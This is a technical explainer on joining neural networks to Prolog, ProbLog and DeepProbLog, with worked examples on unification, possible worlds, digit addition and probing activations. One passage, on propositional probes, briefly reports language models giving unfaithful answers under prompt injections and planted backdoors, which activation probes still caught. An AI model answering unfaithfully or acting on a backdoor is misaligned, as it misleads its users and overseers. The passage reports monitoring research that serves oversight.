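# Connecting neural networks to Prolog, inductive logic programming and statistical relational learning

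## Logic programs, rule learning and relational models: the background

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with programs that reason with explicit symbols. Here, those programs use logical statements, such as `left_of(cup, plate)`, and rules that derive new statements from existing ones. Most of these logical methods are older than current neural networks. Prolog, a programming language from the early 1970s, answers questions by searching for proofs. Inductive logic programming learns rules from examples, and statistical relational learning attaches probabilities or weights to logical statements so that programs can handle uncertain information.

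A neural network takes in an image or a sentence as a list of numbers (a vector), passes it through layers of arithmetic and returns another vector. Training uses the gradient, which measures how much the error changes when a weight changes slightly, and so gives the direction in which to move each weight. Prolog works with statements such as `left_of(cup, plate)`. It either finds a proof of a statement or doesn't, which leaves no gradient to train with, and it can't match a vector of pixel values to the statements in its rules. Connecting the two therefore requires turning vectors into statements and carrying a training signal from the statements back to the weights.

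### How Prolog answers a question

Four lines are enough for a small program about a family:

```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(ann, carl).
parent(carl, dora).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

`parent(ann, bob)` is an atom, with `parent` as its predicate and `ann` and `bob` as its arguments. An atom on a line of its own is a fact. The last line is a rule. In it, `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and capital letters mark variables, which stand for any object. The rule means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. Facts and rules together form a logic program. A query to the program consists of one or more atoms, which may contain variables. To find out whose grandparent Ann is, a user types `grandparent(ann, W)`.

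Prolog's basic operation is unification, which finds values for variables that make two atoms identical. Apt's *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog* gives a short procedure for it. If the predicates differ, unification fails. Otherwise the procedure compares the arguments in pairs. Two different constants, such as `ann` and `carl`, cause failure. A variable takes the term it is paired with as its value, and that value replaces the variable everywhere else. Variables on both sides can receive values, so unifying `f(X, a)` with `f(b, Y)` sets X to `b` and Y to `a`. The procedure assigns only the values needed to make the atoms identical, so a variable paired only with unbound variables gets no specific value.

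The query then runs as follows.

1. Prolog looks for a line whose left side unifies with `grandparent(ann, W)`. Only the rule does. X becomes `ann`, Z and W become the same variable, and two goals remain: `parent(ann, Y)` and `parent(Y, W)`.
2. Prolog takes the left goal first and reads the program from the top. The fact `parent(ann, bob)` unifies, so Y becomes `bob` and the remaining goal is `parent(bob, W)`.
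3. No fact has `bob` as its first argument, so this goal fails. Prolog goes back to the last point where it had another line to try and undoes the value of Y. This is backtracking.
4. The next fact, `parent(ann, carl)`, sets Y to `carl`. The goal `parent(carl, W)` unifies with the third fact, and Prolog answers W = `dora`.

If the user asks for another answer, the search resumes, finds nothing and ends with "no". The same program also works in the other direction, so `grandparent(G, dora)` returns Ann. Apt emphasizes this because a procedure in most other languages fixes in advance which arguments are inputs and which are outputs.

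*Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) treats unification and depth-first search as part of what makes a language Prolog. Because the search order is fixed, a query for `p` loops forever given the rule `p :- p.`, even though the rule is harmless as logic. Datalog, a restricted relative of Prolog, excludes nested terms such as lists, so it is always possible to decide whether a query follows from a program. Answer set programming looks for complete assignments of true and false that satisfy the whole program, rather than searching for proofs.

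In *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) sort hybrid systems by the same difference between proofs and assignments. In systems that search for proofs, the proof determines the structure of the computation, and the trained system still uses the rules. In systems that treat rules as constraints, the rules usually become a penalty during training, and the network then runs without them.

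Facts and rules of this kind state only what is true, so Prolog handles "not" through negation as failure. The query `not parent(bob, dora)` succeeds exactly when the search for a proof of `parent(bob, dora)` fails. Treating whatever the program cannot prove as false is called the closed world assumption. New information can therefore cancel an old conclusion, since adding the fact `parent(bob, dora)` makes the negated query fail. If a neural network supplies the facts and overlooks a pedestrian in a camera image, a rule containing `not pedestrian(P)` will fire as if the road were empty.

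Negation in Prolog can give unexpected answers when the negated query contains a variable that has no value yet. Someone who types `not parent(P, dora)` to ask who is not Dora's parent gets the answer "no". Prolog finds that Carl is a parent of Dora, so the inner query succeeds and its negation fails, and Prolog never checks Ann or Bob. Apt's remedy is to generate a candidate first and then test it, as in `person(P), not parent(P, dora)`, with a `person` fact for each family member.

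### Rules from examples, numbers on rules

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns logical rules from facts. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) defines the task using background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. The learner searches for a set of rules H such that B and H together entail every positive example and no negative one. Suppose Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, Claire and Dave are estate agents, Alice and Claire enjoy Lego, and only Alice is happy. The rule `happy(A) :- lego_builder(A)` wrongly makes Bob happy, and `happy(A) :- enjoys_lego(A)` wrongly makes Claire happy. A rule with both conditions in its body covers only Alice, so the learner returns it. Real examples contain errors, so most systems look for rules that cover many positive examples and few negative ones. Aleph, for example, scores rules by subtracting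 the number of negative examples covered from the number of positive ones. ILP can learn from very few examples, and people can read the learned rules and add them to the background knowledge for the next task. The search is difficult because the number of candidate rules becomes enormous unless the user restricts their form beforehand.

Statistical relational learning (SRL) studies models that combine relations between objects, expressed in logic, with probability. Ordinary machine learning starts from a single table with one row per object and assumes that the rows are independent. As *Lifted Graphical Models* (2011) explains, many domains break that assumption, with several types of object, relations between them and noisy data. For example, whether Mary smokes may depend on whether John does, if he influences her. SRL systems write such dependencies as logical rules but differ in where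 they attach numbers. ProbLog, a probabilistic extension of Prolog, gives each uncertain fact a probability and keeps the rules strict. Markov logic gives each rule a weight, so that breaking the rule makes a situation less probable but not impossible.

### Possible worlds

Probabilities on facts need a precise meaning, and the standard way to give them one is to consider every way the facts could turn out. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, use the example of a burglar alarm. In ProbLog its core is:

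```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
```

The number in front of each fact is the probability that the fact holds, independently of the other. Prolog's search would find two proofs of `alarm`, one through each rule, and it is tempting to add their probabilities and get 0.3. But two uncertain facts give four possible worlds, and the alarm sounds in three of them:

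| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability of this world | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | yes |
| no | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | no |

The alarm therefore has probability 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.28. Adding the two proofs counts the world with both a burglary and an earthquake twice, which accounts for the extra 0.02. In general, the probability of a query q is

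P(q) = Σ P(w), summed over all worlds w in which q holds,

where P(w) multiplies together p for every fact that is true in w and 1 − p for every fact that is false. This sum is the weighted model count of the formula "burglary or earthquake".

Unlike the addition above, multiplying the probabilities of the parts gives the correct result if the parts share no uncertain facts. For example, if Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, whatever set it off, and calls whenever it sounds and she hears it, the probability of a call is 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14, where 0.28 is the probability that the alarm sounds.

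Listing every world soon becomes impractical because each additional fact doubles the number of worlds, and thirty facts give more than a billion. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) works through the alarm program world by world, then turns to other methods for this reason. The usual method is knowledge compilation, which rewrites the formula as a circuit of sums and products, though the circuit can also grow exponentially.

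ProbLog also lets a user declare a set of alternatives of which exactly one holds, for instance that an earthquake is absent with probability 0.4, mild with 0.4 and severe with 0.2. The hybrids depend on this feature because a neural network that classifies images produces the same kind of list, with one probability per class, adding up to 1.

### Adding two handwritten digits

In the simplest hybrid, a network reads the raw input and outputs probabilities for a few concepts, the intermediate symbols. The reasoner takes those concepts as uncertain facts, applies its rules and returns an answer. Manhaeve and colleagues demonstrated this on a task that has since become the field's stock example; *XLOG* (2026), which describes an engine for running such programs on graphics processors, still calls it canonical. The input is a pair of images of handwritten digits and the answer is their sum.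 One rule does the reasoning:

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, D1), digit(Y, D2), Z is D1 + D2.
```

X and Y are images, `is` evaluates the arithmetic, and the network supplies the probabilities for `digit`, which makes it a neural predicate.

The training data label each pair of digit images only with the sum of the digits, which is weak supervision. An image of a 3 and an image of a 5 have the label 8, and neither image has a label of its own. One sum doesn't determine the digits, since nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 8, but many examples together do. Suppose the network reads every image of the digit a as some digit f(a). Some training pairs show the digit a twice and have the label 2a. If the network gets these sums right, then f(a) + f(a) = 2a, so f(a) = a, and it reads every digit correctly.

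*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) compares a network trained through the addition rule with four versions in which a learned neural layer replaced the rule. The network trained with the rule identified 95.4% of digits correctly, while the other four scored between 8.6% and 13.2%, roughly the accuracy of random guessing. The comparison is a little unfair, because a learned layer can produce correct sums from any internal code for the digits, and nothing in its training ties a particular output to the numeral 3. The results are therefore good evidence that the rule ties outputs to the right digits, but poor evidence about whether plain networks can learn to add. Training took 168 seconds with the rule and 20 to 22 seconds without it.

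### From threshold units to neural predicates

The idea of relating neurons to logic goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that simple threshold units can compute "and", "or" and "not". According to *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017), the subject then saw little research until the 1990s. In 1994 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published KBANN, which turned rules into a network. It laid out the proofs of the queries as a tree and made each node a unit, with weights chosen so that the network gave the same answers as the rules. It then added spare units and connections with no initial effect, so that training could correct the rules and fill in missing ones. In 1999 Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha's CILP used recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back in as inputs, to apply rules repeatedly until nothing new followed.

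These systems could use only limited forms of logic. KBANN's rules could not contain variables or refer to themselves, so it could not express the grandparent rule above. *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that the early designs could not learn representations from large, noisy data, which became the main strength of later networks.

Work on logic and probability developed separately from neural-symbolic research. Stephen Muggleton founded ILP as a field in 1991, SRL took shape around 2000, and Markov logic and ProbLog followed in 2006 and 2007. In *From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2020), De Raedt, Dumančić and colleagues were surprised that the SRL and neural-symbolic communities had so little to do with each other, given that both were combining logic with learning. There were exceptions, such as the 2009 work in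 which Marco Lippi and Paolo Frasconi made Markov logic depend on feature vectors describing the objects.

DeepProbLog introduced the term "neural predicate" in 2018 and reversed KBANN's approach. Manhaeve and colleagues kept the logic language intact, including its variables, recursion and possible worlds, and let networks supply some of the probabilities. Because a network affects the program only through those probabilities, it can have almost any internal design.

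Networks have since become far more capable, and the strongest language models already call theorem provers and solvers as tools. A tighter connection between networks and logic therefore needs a new justification, which depends on two questions. The first is whether learned representations can be put in predicate form, so that `digit(X, 3)` holds when X shows a 3. The second is whether the connection is worth making, when symbolic inference takes a lot of computation and a network alone can do so much.

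In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) change the digit task so that the only supervision is a rule that the first two digits must add up to the third, with no known sum. A network that reads every image as 0 then satisfies the rule, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. They see opportunities for neurosymbolic AI in efficiency, safety guarantees and explanations that a person can trace. They also point out that exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

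## Getting a neural network to output facts

In the digit-addition program, the task determines what the network passes to the reasoner. The program has one neural predicate, `digit`, whose first argument is a whole image and whose second is one of ten values. But for a photograph of a kitchen table, the programmer has to decide which statements about the table the program can contain, what counts as an object, which output layer produces the probabilities, and whether the reasoner receives those probabilities or only true or false values.

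### Choosing the vocabulary

The vocabulary lists the predicates, the number and types of their arguments, and the values those arguments can take. The program receives only facts that the vocabulary can express, so without a predicate for damage it cannot distinguish a cracked cup from an intact one.

Types rule out meaningless atoms before the network computes anything. *XLOG* gives every argument a type, such as integer or symbol, and rejects a program that uses one argument in two incompatible ways. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for planning from images, allows only objects of type `movable` as the argument of `holding`. Types also leave fewer atoms to evaluate. With seven movable objects and three containers, `inside` has 90 possible atoms without types (ten objects, each paired with nine others) and 7 × 3 = 21 with them.

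The form of a predicate affects the rules. If colour is a value, as in `colour(cup, red)`, one rule covers every colour:

```
same_colour(X, Y) :- colour(X, C), colour(Y, C).
```

With separate predicates `red(cup)` and `blue(cup)`, the program needs one such rule per colour.

*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) gives a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) a list of object types and predicates to fill in. The list has to cover everything in the scene, but unnecessary entries can confuse the model. For some tasks, no fixed list is enough. In Bongard problems, a set of visual puzzles from 1970, the solver has to find the rule that separates two groups of drawings. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) describes each puzzle as requiring new perceptual primitives.

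A predicate is also useless if the input doesn't contain enough information to tell whether it is true. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) used a program that applies rules from a forestry database to identify plants from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. Among people shown the photographs, agreement about texture was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No network can reliably output `glossy(leaf)` from pictures like these. A network may also learn a different meaning for a predicate than its name suggests. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who writes ten yes/no predicates for the left digit of a sum and ten for the right. A network that learns only from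 the sums may use the first ten for the right digit.

### Where the arguments come from

In the digit task, each image is one object, so the predicates' arguments are given. For a photograph, the arguments usually come from an object detector, a network that draws labelled boxes around objects. Each box becomes a constant, such as `obj1`, and the predicate network takes the contents of the box as input. If the detector misses an object, all atoms about that object will be missing too.

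Object slots avoid the need for labelled boxes. A slot is a vector that the network learns to fill with one object. In slot attention, the best-known version, a softmax across a fixed number of slots divides each image patch among them, each slot is updated from its share of the patches, and these two steps repeat a few times. Slots have no fixed order, so a cup may be in slot 2 for one image and slot 5 for the next. Anyone who trains predicates on slots with labels therefore has to match the labels to the slots first.

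Boxes and slots both address the binding problem, which is to keep "red" with the cup and "blue" with the plate. Suppose a network represented a scene by adding up one vector per feature. A red cup and a blue plate would give

v(red) + v(cup) + v(blue) + v(plate),

and a blue cup and a red plate would give the same sum. All four features would be correct, and nobody could recover `colour(cup, red)` from them. With one vector per object, the cup's vector contains no blue. Another remedy is a separate code for every combination, but ten colours and a hundred kinds of object then need 1,000 codes instead of 110.

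People make binding errors too. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) describes Anne Treisman's theory that attention combines the features at one location at a time, and that without attention people may mix up the features of different objects, such as by giving a circle the colour of the square beside it. Vision-language models process all patches in parallel, without combining features one location at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) tested one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on finding a target among distractors, and traced its errors to interference between the overlapping codes of objects that share features.

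Plain accuracy doesn't distinguish binding errors from colour errors, though they need different fixes. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates them using images with several objects of the same class, such as people in tops of different colours. A wrong answer counts as misbinding only if it is correct for one of the other people, so a colour nobody is wearing doesn't count.

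Large pretrained networks may already solve part of this problem. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) tested networks that represent an image as one vector per patch, and found that a small classifier could reliably predict from two patch vectors whether the patches belonged to the same object. The effect was strongest in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The study suggests that explicit modules such as slots may be unnecessary, though it did not show that the networks use this information in later tasks. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) repeated the test while controlling for object size, which correlates with the distance between patches in natural images. It found that the signal extends only a limited distance across the image, which is a reason to keep a detector for large objects.

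### Three kinds of output layer

A softmax suits values that exclude one another. The network computes a score z for each value, and value i receives the probability

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all values j.

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for red, blue and green into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. ProbLog can take these directly as a list of alternatives. They add up to 1 even if the cup is yellow, so the list needs a value such as `other`.

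Properties that can hold together, such as red, wooden and broken, each get their own yes/no output, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A softmax over "red" and "wooden" would wrongly lower one probability whenever the other rose. Separate outputs cause a different problem when properties exclude each other. If they give 0.7 for entirely red and 0.6 for entirely blue, the reasoner assigns probability 0.42 to worlds in which a cup is both, unless a rule forbids it.

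Relations need a scorer that takes two objects. A common one is the bilinear form, which *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* uses to decide whether two patches share an object:

s(x, y) = xᵀ W y + b.

Here x and y are the vectors of the two objects, W is a learned matrix, b is a learned number, and σ(s) is the probability of the relation. To represent `left_of`, for example, suppose each vector contains the object's distance from the left edge followed by a 1, so the cup is (2, 1) and the plate is (5, 1). If W has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) and b is 0, then s is the second object's distance minus the first's. For `left_of(cup, plate)`, s is 3, which gives a probability of 0.95. For `left_of(plate, cup)`, s is −3, which gives 0.05. A symmetric W would give both orders the same score, which is right for "same object" but wrong for "left of".

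A scorer can also learn a relation without labels for it. *XLOG* reports a network that learned a two-place proximity predicate on a public set of videos only from the answers of the rules that used it. The network matched a hand-set geometric test on held-out accuracy, but when the developers put the same detector inside a harder search for rules, the result did not hold up under ten-fold cross-validation.

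### Hard facts or probabilities

If an image contains ten objects, described by five yes/no attributes and four two-place relations, the attributes give 10 × 5 = 50 atoms. Each relation covers 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of objects, so the four relations add 360 atoms, for a total of 410. A network that gets each atom right 99% of the time, with independent errors, makes about four errors per image on average and gets every atom right in about 1.6% of images (0.99⁴¹⁰). To get every atom right in 90% of images, it could make at most about one error per 3,900 atoms.

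The calculation is too pessimistic in some respects. A query that depends on three atoms still has a 97% chance of getting all three right. Errors also cluster, since a misplaced box spoils all the atoms about one object, so more images are free of errors than if errors were independent. But 99% accuracy can also be less impressive than it sounds, because most atoms are false. If only 20 of the 410 are true, a network that always outputs "false" is 95% accurate, yet its recall, the share of true atoms it finds, is zero. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) includes a pipeline that lists every possible atom automatically and has the model remove the false ones, out of concern that recall would be low if the model simply wrote down the atoms it saw.

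Planners usually need each fact to be either true or false. In *STRIPS-WM* (2026), an image classifier outputs one probability per predicate, and the system rounds each to true or false before it searches for a plan. This is simple and fast, but 0.51 and 0.99 both become true. *SkillWrapper* (2025) uses a vision-language model to classify the predicates for two robots. It found that a single flipped truth value could make planning fail, even though one robot's model had only 11 possible atoms.

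Probabilities preserve information about which atoms are likely to be wrong. Suppose 390 of the 410 atoms are almost certain and the other 20 have probability 0.8. The expected number of errors is again four, but the program can treat the 390 as certain and weigh the roughly one million combinations of the other 20, as the possible-worlds calculation does for the burglar alarm.

A network's output probabilities can serve as the probabilities of logical atoms only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the atoms with probability 0.8 are true. To check this, one groups the predictions by probability and compares each group's average with the fraction that turned out true. Small errors compound when a rule combines several atoms. Three independent atoms at 0.99 have a joint probability of 0.97, but if such atoms are true only 90% of the time, the correct figure is 0.73.

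Temperature scaling is a common fix. It divides all the scores by a number T, fitted on held-out labelled examples. With T = 2, the probability of red in the example above drops from 0.67 to 0.51, while the order of the colours stays the same. Relation scorers need a further check because developers often train them on equal numbers of true and false pairs. If only one pair in ten is true in real images, an output of 0.9 from such a scorer corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

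Marra and colleagues point out that restricting an output to between 0 and 1 does not make it behave as a probability. If two independent events have probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, the probability that both occur is 0.14, but a generic network that receives the two numbers can learn to combine them in any other way. Marra and colleagues also treat independence between atoms as a modelling choice, since graphical models and Markov logic can represent atoms that depend on each other.

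### Asking a vision-language model

A pretrained vision-language model might remove the need to collect data and train a neural predicate. A template turns `holding(bowl)` into the question "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the model's yes or no answer becomes the truth value of `holding(bowl)`.

Merler and colleagues tested this by screening 21 open models and running the best five on 150 planning tasks, half about stacking coloured blocks and half set in a simulated household. In one condition, the model chose the actions itself from the image. In the other, it only answered questions about atoms, while a symbolic planner chose the actions and queried the model before and after each one.

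| | Model chooses the actions | Model supplies atoms to a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 9% of tasks solved | 46% |
| Household | 34% | 5% |

In the blocks tasks, the stronger models were nearly perfect on predicates such as `leftOf` and `on`. In the household tasks, even the strongest model stayed below 90% accuracy on `nextto`, `open` and `reachable`. An episode can require up to 120 answers. If any error made the episode fail, 99% accuracy would give a 30% chance of success, and 90% accuracy would give almost none. When the model wrongly denied a precondition, the planner could reach a dead end. When it wrongly confirmed one, the robot kept attempting an impossible action.

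The household result is weaker evidence about vision than it seems. When the researchers gave one of the models blank images, its success rate at choosing actions fell from 16% to 4% on the blocks tasks but stayed at 24% on the household tasks. A model can often guess what to do in a kitchen from the text alone, but it needs the picture to produce the atoms. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, showed the same pattern, though newer models have since overtaken it.

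Asking the model more than once is a simple safeguard against wrong answers. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) asks about each atom in five paraphrases and takes the majority answer. If each answer were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 99% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because all five answers come from the same model and the same image, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A four-to-one vote is also not a calibrated probability of 0.8. When the paraphrases agree, the system also asks the model whether the view is good enough to trust the answer, and if it isn't, the robot looks for a better viewpoint.

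Stein and colleagues compared prompted models with networks trained through the program itself. In both cases, a fixed program reasoned over the symbols. The trained networks were ahead by 11 percentage points on adding five handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on leaves. The prompted models were ahead by 39 points on family relations described in text and 15 on questions about scenes of simple objects, and larger prompted models generally did better. The prompted models were also less sensitive to noise. When the researchers added 3% noise to the images, accuracy on the formulas fell by 6 points for the prompted models and 21 for the trained networks.

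The 31-point leaf result is weaker evidence for training than it appears. The researchers showed people the leaves that only the trained network had classified correctly, and a majority rejected the network's symbols for the edge and the shape. The network had apparently learned whatever symbols made the program return the right species.

In 2024, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues found in *Bongard in Wonderland* that vision-language models had trouble with concepts as simple as a spiral, even when the question named the concept. Models have improved greatly since, but in October 2026 Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues still noted in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* that widely used open-weight language models can struggle to identify the symbols in data. They had models translate written rules into logic, and gave them the name and meaning of every variable so that this weakness wouldn't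 distort the results.

### Reading atoms out of hidden layers

A model's answers can differ from what its activations encode, and asking it questions takes one query per atom. Researchers have therefore tried to read atoms directly from the activations of a frozen network with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) did this for small text worlds, using propositions about single objects and pairs of objects. For a relation, its probe averaged the activations at all mentions of the two objects.

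In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) decode complete atoms from a model's activations. From the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." they get `WorksAs(Greg, nurse)` and `WorksAs(Laura, physicist)`. Some probes find the names and others find the values. A binding probe then pairs them, because bound items have similar coordinates in one subspace of the activations. The researchers trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In three settings where the models answered unfaithfully, including prompt injections and planted backdoors, the decoded atoms still matched the text. However, the probes cover only a fixed vocabulary. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that such a method can't produce a proposition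 nobody anticipated, because each kind of concept needs its own probe.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers an explanation of why simple linear probes work. Suppose the activations encode a sum of products, f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ, where f₁ and f₂ are the vectors for "red" and "blue", and r₁ and r₂ are the vectors for the roles "colour of the cup" and "colour of the plate". Unlike a plain sum of features, this sum changes when the colours are swapped. If the role vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, multiplying by r₁ returns f₁, and a linear probe can do this multiplication. For digit sequences and simple sentences, the study derived probes from this structure without training them separately. These probes largely matched trained ones and did badly at the same positions.

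Language models also represent relations. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts such as one in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the place names formed a grid, with the person along one axis and the relation along the other. Moving an activation across the grid changed which answer the model was most likely to give, while moving it in random directions had little effect. The grid position is close to a fact like `lives_in(jose, berlin)`, but the axes number people and relations in order of mention, so the name `lives_in` has to come from somewhere else.

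Whether a network forms such bindings depends on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". When they swapped the internal markers that tie attributes to their owners, the network's answer switched in 23% of cases if the training vocabulary had five words and in nearly all cases if the vocabulary was larger. The answer switched in 44% of cases if every word had always played the same role in training. A plain network without attention, the mechanism that lets language models relate distant words, developed the same kind of marker.

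Longer inputs are harder. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models on texts like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and found that the models locate a pair partly by its position in the list. In the model they examined most closely, position accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour for pairs in the middle of a 20-pair list, and other mechanisms that use the words themselves made up for it. Changes over time are harder still. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) followed objects as they moved between boxes and found no consistent record of the whole situation in the final activations of Llama-3.1-70B. A single vector therefore can't be relied on to contain every atom a reasoner needs at once.

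Vision-language models show a similar mixture of structure and error. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that these models use a location-based index to bind features, and traced binding errors to failures of that index.

Sparse features are easier to interpret than the raw activations that probes read, because they describe an activation by a few directions, each with a readable label. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether such features preserve who did what to whom, the difference between `treated(doctor, nurse)` and `treated(nurse, doctor)`. They gave three language models 2,400 sentences each, built from three pairs (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger), and varied the word order so that position could not reveal the role. A linear probe on the full activations identified the role with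 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy. The sparse version kept the 16 strongest directions from a dictionary with one direction per word. It preserved the words, but accuracy on the role fell to between 57% and 59%, slightly below the accuracy with 16 random directions.

The full activations failed a different test, in which the researchers trained a probe on two of the pairs and tested it on the third. The probe scored about 28%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers attribute this below-chance score to how they set up the probe. Even so, a classifier that finds the agent among doctors and nurses but not among drivers and passengers is not yet a predicate `agent(X)`, because a rule containing X has to work for any object substituted for X.

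## Running a probabilistic logic program on neural outputs and training through it

Once a neural network assigns probabilities to atoms, a logic program can calculate the probability of an answer. The calculation consists of sums and products, so it has a gradient that can be used to train the network. DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues built by adding neural predicates to ProbLog, uses one circuit to compute both the probability and its gradient.

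### From a query to a probability

A neural predicate takes one line:

```
nn(m_digit, [X], Y, [0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9]) :: digit(X, Y).
```

Here `nn` marks the predicate as neural, `m_digit` names the network, X is the input, and Y takes one of the values in the list. For an image `a`, the line stands for ten alternatives, `digit(a, 0)` to `digit(a, 9)`, exactly one of which is true. The network supplies their probabilities, normally through a softmax. A yes/no predicate has a shorter form without Y and the list, and its network returns a single probability.

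*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) traces the query `addition(a, b, 1)`, which tests whether the digits in two images add to 1.

1. The engine grounds the program for this query. It searches backwards from the query and keeps only the rule instances that could prove it, `addition(a, b, 1) :- digit(a, 0), digit(b, 1)` and `addition(a, b, 1) :- digit(a, 1), digit(b, 0)`. The digits 2 to 9 can't contribute to a sum of 1, so they drop out.
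2. The engine runs the network on both images and inserts the results, for instance 0.8 for `digit(a, 0)`, 0.1 for `digit(a, 1)`, 0.2 for `digit(b, 0)` and 0.6 for `digit(b, 1)`. Each image's numbers add up to less than 1 because the other digits share the rest.
3. It joins all proofs into one formula, (`digit(a, 0)` and `digit(b, 1)`) or (`digit(a, 1)` and `digit(b, 0)`).
4. It compiles the formula into a circuit, here a sentential decision diagram, and then replaces every "and" with multiplication and every "or" with addition.
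5. It evaluates the circuit from the bottom up, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

ProbLog already had every step except running the network. The circuit's structure depends on the rules and the query but not on the probabilities, so the engine can store the circuit and reuse it when the probabilities change. In digit addition, the whole training set needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum. This reuse saves time because compilation becomes the slow step as programs grow.

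In general, the probability of an answer is

P(answer) = Σ p₁(c₁) × p₂(c₂) × … × pₙ(cₙ),

summed over all concept assignments (c₁, …, cₙ) from which the rules derive the answer. Here pᵢ(cᵢ) is the network's probability that input i has the value cᵢ. This is the weighted model count from the burglar alarm, with the network's outputs as weights. If the program also contains ordinary uncertain facts, their probabilities enter the products too.

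### The sum 3, by hand

Suppose the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the network returns these probabilities for two images whose label is 3:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Image 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Two assignments give a sum of 3. Either image 1 shows a 1 and image 2 a 2, with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, or image 1 shows a 2 and image 2 a 1, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So P(sum = 3) = 0.42 + 0.04 = 0.46.

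The derivatives follow from the same expression. Image 1's probability for the value 1 appears only in the product with 0.6, so the derivative of P with respect to it is 0.6. For the value 2 the derivative is 0.2, and for the value 0 it is zero, because no pair of values that sums to 3 in this example includes a 0.

DeepProbLog computes derivatives like these for any circuit by storing a probability and its derivatives at each node. An addition node adds the probabilities and adds the derivatives. A multiplication node applies the product rule, so (a, a′) times (b, b′) is (ab, ba′ + ab′). In the burglar alarm example, the alarm sounds if there is a burglary, or an earthquake without a burglary. If it sounds, Mary calls with probability 0.5.

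| Node | Probability | Derivative for burglary | Derivative for earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| burglary | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| no burglary | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| earthquake | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| no burglary × earthquake | 0.18 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| alarm (sum of the first and fourth rows) | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| call (alarm × 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

One pass through the circuit therefore yields both the answer and everything that training needs from the program.

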